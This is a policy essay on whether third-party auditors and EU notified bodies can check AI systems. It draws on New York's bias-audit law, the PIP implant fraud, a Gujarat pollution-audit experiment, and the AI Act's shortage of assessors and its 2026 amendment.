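In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not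 apply to them.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. Selective publication may partly explain why so few were that low, but their data cannot prove it.

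In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports by 11 auditors, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs from the earlier figure partly because each audit can contain many ratios. A full audit has up to 23, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their 14 combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 41% of audits with all 23 would have at least one below that threshold.

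### What the published audits leave uncertain

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. To see how much it could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have had:

lowest rate = *s* / (*n* + *x*), highest rate = (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*),

where *n* is the number of known applicants from the group, *s* is how many of them the tool selected, and *x* is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.83. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 250 / 1,200, or 20.8%, and their ratio would be 0.69. If it selected all of them, the ratio would be 1.25.

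Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if applicants with missing information had the same mix of groups as the others. The second assumption is more realistic, though people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

Some audits contained almost no evidence about real applicants. The law's rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will make a tool look fair whatever it does in practice. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

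### Who counts as independent?

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part, so the interviews show what kinds of problems occurred but not how common they were.

The law defines an independent auditor mainly as one with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. Interviewees disagreed about what else independence required. Many of them audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some also sold advice on data management or legal compliance. Two said the advisory work paid better than the audits. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit and considered that independent.

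Some of these arrangements had a practical justification, as one auditor had needed to work closely with clients to improve their data before it could do a good audit. But an auditor that has sold a client a data system is then judging its own work. For much the same reason, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

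Auditors also depended on vendors for data that the law did not require vendors to provide. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get it. The same auditor said the rules offered so little guidance on selecting data that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose records that gave excellent results. Others reported that auditors still guessed people's race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women. Cen and Alur observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

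### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

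The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and might benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

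The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including more thorough reviews of audits and better handling of complaints. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which may show whether the audits affect them too.

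New York's experience is weak evidence about whether bias audits can work, because few employers published one and the city did little to make them do so. But it shows that requiring companies to hire an auditor accomplishes little if they decide for themselves whether the law covers them, no audit result counts as a failure, and hardly anyone checks the auditor's work.

### The breast implants that a notified body approved

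Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen recount in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that around 2000 its managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. A woman could find out which gel her implants contained only by having them removed. Early studies found that PIP implants ruptured and leaked more often than others, and several health agencies advised women to have them taken out.

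PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. EU law required it to assess PIP's quality management system, examine the file describing the implants' design, and check that PIP kept following its approved procedures. TÜV visited the factory for eight assessments between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined an implant or audited PIP's business records. The paperwork described a compliant product, so an assessor who relied on it was unlikely to discover that PIP was making a different one.

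Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do, and its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or check business records. However, if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies work to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients could claim damages from them.

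Under this standard, an assessor must look harder only after a warning sign appears, but an assessor who announces every visit and reads only the manufacturer's documents will see few warning signs.

### The French lawsuits

French courts took more than a decade to settle TÜV's liability. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered the company to pay each claimant €3,000, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, annulled that reversal in 2018. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had failed to ask whether PIP's accounts would have shown it was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

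In a separate case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) concluded that surprise inspections would have exposed the fraud, and that an obvious mismatch over several years should have led to them. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the ruling covered more than 13,000 women, with €3,000 for each. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a Paris appeal court also held TÜV liable three months later, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, and that the Cour de cassation confirmed in 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties of "control, prudence and vigilance". The Cour de cassation ruled against certifiers again in two PIP cases in 2024, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac's *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

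It is unclear how easily TÜV could have caught PIP. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. If so, a quick look at the accounts might have revealed nothing. A German appeal court thought the fraud was too sophisticated for TÜV to be expected to discover. The Aix judges disagreed, and their reasoning suggests a good test, which is to compare what a company claims to have made with what it bought. An assessor could also ask the gel supplier for its sales figures, which PIP did not control.

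An AI provider could commit a similar fraud by giving its notified body a balanced data set and training the product on a different one. The technical documentation would be consistent, and a data audit would examine the wrong data. To detect this, the assessor could compare digital fingerprints of the files with the provider's training logs, or have the provider retrain the model on the submitted data and see whether it behaves like the product on sale. Annex VII allows further tests but does not specifically require either of these. It also does not mention surprise visits, although the EU's standard module H1, on which it is largely based, permits them and medical device law now requires them.

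### The experiment in Gujarat

Many industrial plants in Gujarat must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it for two years and left the rest under the old one.

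The new system made four changes:

- Each plant received an auditor at random and could not choose its own.
- A central fund paid all auditors the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the original visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had picked a passing number without measuring anything.

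Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system's false reports came more from bad incentives than from a lack of skill.

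The experiment is unusually strong evidence because the researchers assigned plants at random and measured pollution themselves. But they introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Assigning auditors at random might do little without repeat measurements, for example. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure.

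AI would be harder to audit in this way. Engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, which can be checked against a legal limit, but AI assessors may reasonably disagree about which groups to compare or whether the data are "sufficiently representative". Paying assessors to agree with a second assessor could therefore reward conventional judgements over correct ones. The Gujarat system is better suited to the parts of an AI assessment that have a right answer, such as whether a reported error rate is accurate or whether the test data overlap with the training data.

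### How the AI Act compares

Article 31 of the AI Act largely repeats the independence rules in the EU's template for product laws, described earlier, and adds that a notified body must be independent of the provider's competitors. These rules would prohibit several practices that Groves and colleagues found in New York, such as audits by another department of the same company.

They would not have prevented what happened with PIP. TÜV was a separate company that PIP chose and paid, and as far as the court rulings show, it did not design implants or own part of PIP.

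| | New York | PIP | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Employer | Maker | Plant | Random assignment | Usually the provider |
| Who pays? | Employer | Maker | Plant | Central fund | Provider |
| Is there a pass mark? | No | Yes, in law and standards | Yes, numerical limits | Yes, the same limits | Legal requirements, mostly without numbers |
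| Does anyone routinely repeat the assessor's tests? | No | No | No | Yes, a random sample | No |

The AI Act has some protections that New York's law lacks, including a duty to refuse systems that fail, supervision by a national authority and the sharing of information about refusals. But assessors have an incentive similar to the one in Gujarat's old system, because a strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one.

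### Would the proposed reforms work?

Random assignment would stop providers from choosing a lenient body. The AI Act already does something similar for systems under the Commission's AI Office, where the Commission delegates the assessment to a notified body. Extending this to other systems would be difficult while few bodies are ready to assess AI, and a body that knows about face recognition may know little about medical scans. The authority could choose at random from the bodies qualified for each type of system, but this would accomplish little if only one or two qualify.

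Central payment would complement random assignment. Providers could pay a fee into a common fund, which would then pay the assessor. The fee would be hard to set. A pollution audit in Gujarat is a fairly standard job, but assessing an AI system might take two days or two months. A fixed amount per system would give assessors a reason to hurry, while a daily rate would give them a reason to take too long. Setting different fees for different types of system seems workable, and an overpaid assessor is probably a smaller problem than one who fears losing the client.

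Repeat checks look like the most promising reform for AI, and the EU could add them without replacing its market for notified bodies. A second assessor can run the same tests on a stored copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. The provider would have to keep the exact version the first assessor examined and its test data. The Comptroller's review in New York worked much like a repeat check and found many problems that the first review had missed.

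Liability gives an assessor a reason to be careful even when nobody repeats its work. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their member state assumes the liability, but EU law leaves national courts to decide when victims can claim. In the PIP case, France's highest civil court did not definitively confirm TÜV's liability until 13 years after the fraud came to light. Lawsuits would be an even weaker remedy for biased hiring software, because rejected applicants rarely know that the software harmed them. Heavy liability could also discourage new assessors from entering a market that already has too few.

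In July 2026 Burnat and Davidson proposed combining independent audit rights with penalties based on the harm an AI vendor's products cause. These penalties would give a vendor a reason to reduce harm even if its paperwork were perfect. But someone would still have to notice the harm and trace it to the product, and the vendor could go bankrupt before paying, as PIP did.

The model also assumes that audit rights put real pressure on the vendor. In the earlier example, strong audit rights cut the chance of harm from 37% to zero. If lenient auditors applied only a fifth as much pressure, the same equations would put the chance of harm at about 19%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a right to audit does much less to prevent harm if the auditor wants to please the vendor.

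Groves and colleagues suggest an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work, and can fine or ban them. An AI equivalent would be especially useful for overseeing voluntary auditors and those working under laws like New York's, which let almost anyone without a financial stake call themselves an auditor. In the EU, notifying authorities already supervise notified bodies, so a new board would add most by re-examining actual assessments. If it only reviewed the assessors' procedures, it could repeat TÜV's mistake with PIP.

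A cheaper reform, recommended by Gerchick and colleagues, is for companies to submit their audits to a public agency, which would publish them in a standard format and keep old versions available. During the group's research, some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. A public archive would make it easier to spot missing audits, duplicated results and auditors who never report a problem.

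### Would public inspectors do better?

One argument for private assessment is that public inspectors fail too. New York's department missed most of the problems that the Comptroller found, and it blamed a lack of resources. Governments also struggle to match AI companies' salaries for people with the necessary skills. Public inspectors have no clients to please, but they may face political pressure or long backlogs.

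More public inspections do not always help much either. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the team behind the Gujarat audit experiment, describes another experiment in which the state's regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The paper attributes this to inspectors already being good at finding the worst polluters, so the random visits mostly went to plants with less serious violations. If inspectors with a limited budget receive warning signs, they may therefore do better to follow those up than to make more random visits.

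Private assessors also have reputations to protect. If a certifier approves dangerous products, buyers may stop trusting its certificates, and careful manufacturers may go elsewhere. This pressure should work best when buyers can see failures and want a strict assessor. An airline buying engine parts, for example, has good reason to prefer a certifier that rejects bad parts.

A reputation for leniency can also attract customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private stations. Stations with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted to pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust were not the stations' customers. New York's bias audits are similar, because the employer pays for the audit and a bad audit harms the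 applicants. TÜV Rheinland had a valuable international reputation but still did not examine any PIP implants.

A shortage of public inspectors is a reason to use them selectively. Suppose a notified body assesses 40 AI systems a year, and a public authority repeats four of those assessments, chosen at random. If half of the body's certificates are unjustified and the authority recognises every bad one it checks, the authority has about a 94% chance of finding at least one that year. If only one certificate in ten is unjustified, the chance falls to about 35%. A small public team could catch a habitually lenient assessor quickly, but it would need several years, or good tips, to catch one that is occasionally careless.

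## Why are there so few notified bodies for AI?

Before an assessment body can issue a certificate under the AI Act, its government must set up an authority that can designate it, someone must verify its competence, and the Commission and the other member states must have time to object. The body also needs standards to assess against and staff who understand machine learning. Nearly all of these steps have run late. Lawmakers responded in 2026 by postponing the rules and letting some existing bodies start work before they have a new designation.

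### Nowhere to apply

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, found that only nine of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve others, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden, had drafted a law, made an announcement or named one of the two. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither.

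An assessment body applies to the authority in its own country, so a laboratory in Vienna can't avoid the delay by applying in Rome. A multinational testing group might use a subsidiary in a country that is ready to take applications, but a small laboratory has to wait.

Germany, home to several of Europe's largest testing companies, has since caught up. Its law took effect on 29 July 2026 and put the Federal Network Agency in charge of implementing the Act, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. In its statement *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, welcomed the law but called for the government to build up the notification process quickly. Once an authority is legally established, it still has to hire people and decide what evidence of AI expertise to accept. In its proposal for the 2026 amendment,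 available on the parliamentary document exchange IPEX, the Commission promised guidelines on the competences and designation of assessment bodies.

### Accreditation is not notification

In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first certification body with accreditation for biometric AI under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which covers remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. The article also describes DEKRA as officially authorised to assess these systems. This overstates its status, because accreditation is evidence of DEKRA's competence, and only a notifying authority can make it a notified body.

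The Netherlands did not yet have a notifying authority, which is needed to designate notified bodies. A Dutch draft law of April 2026 would divide that role among ten sectoral authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, and it was still a draft in June. Once an authority exists, DEKRA's accreditation should speed up its designation as a notified body, partly because it shortens the period in which other governments can object.

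The authoritative count of notified bodies comes from the public list that Article 35 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep up to date. Secondary websites disagree about how many bodies are on it, so their figures are unreliable. Few bodies, if any, are likely to be listed by December 2026. In May, Team-NB, the association of medical device bodies, expected designation procedures to begin only in early 2027, once the EU and national governments had adopted the necessary acts. A country with an authority already in place might move sooner.

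### People who can do the work

The Act requires a notified body to have permanent access to enough staff who know the relevant types of AI and the data behind them. Team-NB (2022) argued that qualified staff at medical device bodies already reviewed AI devices for accuracy, safety and bias. That is hard to reconcile with a position paper on the draft Act, in which Team-NB named attracting AI experts as a main difficulty.

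A shortage of qualified reviewers may be part of the reason. A reviewer who can judge a clinical study of tumour-detection software may not know how to check whether training images leaked into the test set, and someone who can check for leaks may not know which tumours doctors find hardest to see. Few people can do both, and AI companies want to hire many of them.

Incomplete applications take up some of the existing capacity, because each one needs another round of questions and review. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that uncertainty about the rules makes it harder for developers to submit complete applications. Team-NB also feared that bodies would need far more staff if the authorities set very detailed qualification requirements. Its members would have to pay for those staff, but the concern is reasonable, because a rule that requires a separate expert for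 every task could exclude a body whose few experts can do them all.

Suppose a notified body has six AI specialists who each work 200 days a year, and each file takes one specialist 30 days. The body can complete 40 files a year. If 60 arrive each year, 20 will be waiting after one year and 40 after two. Those 40 files are a full year's work, so a company that applies then will wait a year before anyone opens its file.

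Hiring three more specialists would let the body complete 60 files a year, which would only stop the queue from growing. Clearing the queue in two years would mean completing 80 files a year, which would take twelve specialists. Once the queue was cleared, the body would need only nine. A body that expects this may prefer to employ nine and let its clients wait.

### What happened with medical devices

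The EU has already tried to redesignate a whole group of notified bodies, those for medical devices. Its current medical device regulation entered into force in May 2017 and required them all to apply for a new designation under stricter rules. They could apply from November 2017, but the first designation came fourteen months later, in January 2019. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but lawmakers postponed it by a year because of the pandemic.

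Manufacturers could keep selling many existing devices under their old certificates until May 2024. By late 2022 it was clear that the bodies would not be able to replace those certificates in time. The Commission gave these figures in January 2023, when it proposed an extension:

| Medical device certificates | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid under the old rules in April 2022 | 22,793 |
| Of these, due to expire between January and May 2024 | 17,095 |
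| Applications under the new rules by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| Certificates issued under the new rules by October 2022 | 1,990 |
| Certificates expected under the new rules by May 2024, if nothing changed | about 7,000 |

Even the expected total was less than a third of the number of old certificates. Some of the old devices were leaving the market anyway, and many manufacturers had not yet applied, so the bodies did not cause the whole gap. In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, manufacturers reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average. Citeline's *More Flexible Approach Proposed For EU Notified Body Technical Documentation Reviews* also reported that demand for the bodies' services exceeded supply, and attributed some of the delay to poor documentation from manufacturers.

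In March 2023, lawmakers extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers had to apply by May 2024 to benefit. The extension kept useful devices in hospitals, but it also left companies that had paid for early certification with little advantage.

Designating notified bodies could be faster for AI than it was for medical devices. Medical device law requires experts from the Commission and other member states to help assess each applicant, whereas the AI Act leaves the assessment to the national authority and gives other governments a short period to object. But the medical device transition is also a direct cause of the shortage of notified bodies for AI, because the same bodies have to do both jobs. The extended medical device deadlines fall in December 2027 and December 2028, on either side of August 2028, when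 the AI Act's requirements for medical devices begin.

In its May statement, Team-NB said that governments had let almost two years pass "largely unused", and it predicted bottlenecks and a "failed implementation" for medical devices. If designation starts in early 2027, governments will have about eighteen months to designate the bodies, and the bodies must assess the devices in the same period. Team-NB represents notified bodies, which would save money if governments reused the bodies' existing designations, as it has asked, but its forecast is still plausible. If the first AI designations also take fourteen months, they will arrive in spring 2028, a few months before the deadline. At the 2022 pace, an average certificate would then arrive in 2029.

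### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's amendment tries to shorten the process by combining applications, defining what each body is competent to assess, and giving existing product bodies temporary powers.

A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law will be able to submit a single application and undergo a single assessment. A body that already has several product designations needs to apply only once under the AI Act and can reuse documents from its earlier designations. The authority that handles its product designation will also handle the combined procedure by default, which could help in countries that have not yet chosen an AI authority. However, the single application is available only where the product law provides for one. The amendment does not add this procedure to medical device law, so the benefit there depends on further legislation.

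The new Annex XIV to the AI Act contains codes that describe what a notified body may assess. Applicants must use them, and the notifying authority reports them to the Commission.

| Codes | Systems they cover |
|---|---|
| AIP 0102 to 0112 | AI in regulated products, with one code for each of eleven product laws |
| AIB 0201 to 0203 | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition |
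| AIH 0101 | Expert systems and other AI based on symbols, search or optimisation |
| AIH 0201 to 0205 | Machine learning on structured data, audio and other signals, text, or images and video; systems that learn from their environment |
| AIH 0301 | Generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models |
| AIH 0401 | Emerging technologies that no other code covers, including AI agents |

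An assessor of the stadium's face-recognition system described earlier would presumably need AIB 0201 for the use and AIH 0204 for the technology. An assessor of software that infers emotions from voices would need AIB 0203 and AIH 0202. Separate technology codes should stop a body with expertise only in images from certifying a system that analyses speech.

The codes also show why the number of notified bodies is a poor measure of capacity. The 14 codes for products and biometric uses and the 8 for technologies make 112 possible pairs, though many are unlikely. Ten bodies could all be competent in medical images while none could assess emotion recognition. AIH 0401 looks especially hard to apply, because an authority has to judge a body's competence in technologies that may have little in common. The Commission can add or move codes as the technology changes.

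### The temporary powers and their gaps

Under the amended Article 43(3), a body already designated under one of the eleven product laws may assess high-risk AI in those products before it has an AI Act designation, but it must apply for one by 28 January 2028. This is probably the most useful of the changes, since a medical device body can start learning to assess AI while governments build their procedures.

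An existing notified body can assess high-risk AI only if an authority has already checked, as part of the body's existing notification, that it meets the AI Act's rules on independence, competence and staff, including knowledge of AI and data. An authority that designated a body for gas appliances in 2015 is unlikely to have asked about machine learning. Few bodies may qualify if authorities apply the condition strictly, but applying it loosely could let bodies with little knowledge of AI approve AI systems.

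It is also unclear how long the powers last. The amendment's preamble gives them 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end them in January 2028, six months before the requirements for AI in products take effect. Article 43 itself sets January 2028 only as the deadline for applying, and it doesn't require a body to stop work while its application is pending. Treating the date as only an application deadline makes more sense, because otherwise the powers would end just as manufacturers needed them most. But courts use preambles to interpret the law, so a cautious body may want an answer before it signs contracts for 2028.

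The temporary powers do not cover biometric systems that are not part of a regulated product. The requirements for these systems start earlier, in December 2027, and a provider that needs a notified body must find one with a full AI Act designation. The market surveillance authorities that assess such systems for the police may be equally short of specialists.

### Waiting for standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver AI standards by the end of April 2025. CEN-CENELEC announced the first approval in 2026, in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and expected the Commission to publish the reference in the Official Journal later that year. The announcement describes a standard that helps organisations manage AI systems throughout their life cycle. This sounds like the quality management standard discussed earlier, which would not by itself let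 a biometric provider avoid outside assessment.

A notified body can work without standards, but each assessment takes longer because the body must decide for itself what evidence is enough and defend that decision. Team-NB expects the delay in standards to make assessments more complex. Biometric providers can avoid a notified body only once a complete set of standards exists, so demand for notified bodies will also be highest while the fewest are available.

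Much of that demand may vanish once the standards are complete, so testing companies have little reason to invest. A laboratory that hires biometric specialists for 2027 could have little work for them once the last standard appears. Lawmakers have also already delayed the start date once, by 16 months, so a laboratory that paid to prepare for August 2026 has had to bear those costs for longer than planned.

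Companies whose products fall under both the AI Act and a product law may have to wait even longer, because the amendment requires the Commission to request additional standards that cover both. These must build on the AI standards that the Commission has already published, so they are unlikely to be finished first. Separate guidelines on fitting the AI Act into existing quality and risk management are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the product requirements begin.

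### Fees, and the cost of waiting

There are no good figures yet for the price of an AI Act assessment, because hardly anyone has sold one. The Commission's 2021 estimate for verification, described earlier, assumed only a brief review. A supporting study for the same impact assessment estimated a much larger cost for companies without a quality management system, which would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The setup cost is more than the €170,000 that the Commission assumed for developing an average high-risk system, although a company can spread it over several products, and many makers of regulated products already have such a system.

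Besides the simplified documentation form, the Act offers smaller companies some help with costs. Notified bodies must take a company's size into account when they set fees, and the amendment lets more small companies use a simpler quality management system. But these rules could make small clients less attractive to notified bodies. A fully booked body earns more from a large company that submits ten similar products at the standard fee than from a start-up that submits one unusual product at a discount.

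For a start-up, waiting for an assessment may cost more than the assessment itself. If it spends €100,000 a month on salaries and rent and cannot sell its product for a year, the delay costs €1.2 million. A large manufacturer can rely on income from its other products. It may also have a long relationship with a notified body and know what a complete file must contain.

Team-NB has asked officials to consider compensating notified bodies for their rising costs, according to Taylor. Public money would be easiest to justify for training and designation, which a body must pay for before it has any AI clients. A general subsidy could simply raise the bodies' profits while demand exceeds supply. Medical device law requires bodies to publish their standard fees. The AI Act has no similar rule, and adding one would at least let small companies compare prices.

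### Can AI shorten the queue?

Some notified bodies are using AI to review applications for medical devices. At a conference in Lisbon in May 2026, Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD described an internal system trained on documents from volunteer manufacturers (Al-Faruque, *Euro Convergence*, 2026). The system checks whether a file is complete, compares passages for consistency, and identifies references to standards. The French body GMED built an online application portal first and is now deciding where to use AI. It is also looking for a way to review manufacturers' data without moving it out of their systems.

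Completeness checks address a cause of delay, especially if manufacturers can run them before applying, but the saving may be modest. In the earlier example, suppose these checks take a fifth of a specialist's time and AI halves that. The body could then complete about 44 files a year instead of 40, while 60 keep arriving. To match demand, AI would have to cut the time per file by a third, so it would need to help with technical judgement too.

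The law limits how much AI can help with assessments. Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who moderated the panel, explained that the system still rests on the "qualification of people and not qualification of AI models". Qualified staff must approve every finding and decide whether to certify. Fischer added that they must base their decisions on the actual documents, not on an AI summary. If they have to read every document in full, an AI summary saves little time.

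AI could even lengthen some reviews. Vollebregt has noticed that auditors who appear to use it ask more questions, and more polished ones. Manufacturers use AI to write their files, which may get longer as text becomes easier to produce. A manufacturer's AI and an assessor's AI could also overlook the same error. Tom Patten of GMED warned that people take the easiest path, and a tired reviewer with a long queue has a strong reason to accept the software's answer.

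### Does the shortage leave people unprotected?

Most uses on the high-risk list need no notified body, so a shortage of assessors cannot delay them. On this view, the shortage affects only some biometric systems and AI in regulated products.

This is right about queues but not about the whole delay, because the late standards and authorities that hold up the designation of notified bodies also led lawmakers to postpone the requirements for the entire list. Until December 2027, a company that sells hiring software therefore has no duty under Article 10 to examine its training data for bias, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. The shortage of notified bodies could also have a lasting effect by discouraging the Commission from requiring outside assessment for any of these uses.

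Patients are better protected than job applicants during the delay, because notified bodies already assess most medical AI under medical device law. When lawmakers extended the medical device deadlines, the products that stayed on sale had at least passed an older assessment. A face-recognition system that goes on sale in 2026 may never have had an outside assessment, and the exemption for older systems could let it stay on sale without one after the rules begin.

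From December 2027, a new biometric system that needs a certificate could instead not be sold if the shortage kept it from getting one, apart from narrow exceptions for urgent public needs. This would hurt the provider and anyone who would have benefited from the system, but not the people it would have watched. Providers would then have good reason to ask for another postponement, and the medical device extension of 2023 suggests that lawmakers might agree. A shortage of assessors is therefore most dangerous to the public when governments respond by suspending the requirements. They could instead postpone only the outside certificate and keep the requirements on data, testing and documentation in force. Providers would still have to do the work on time, and a notified body could check it when one became available.
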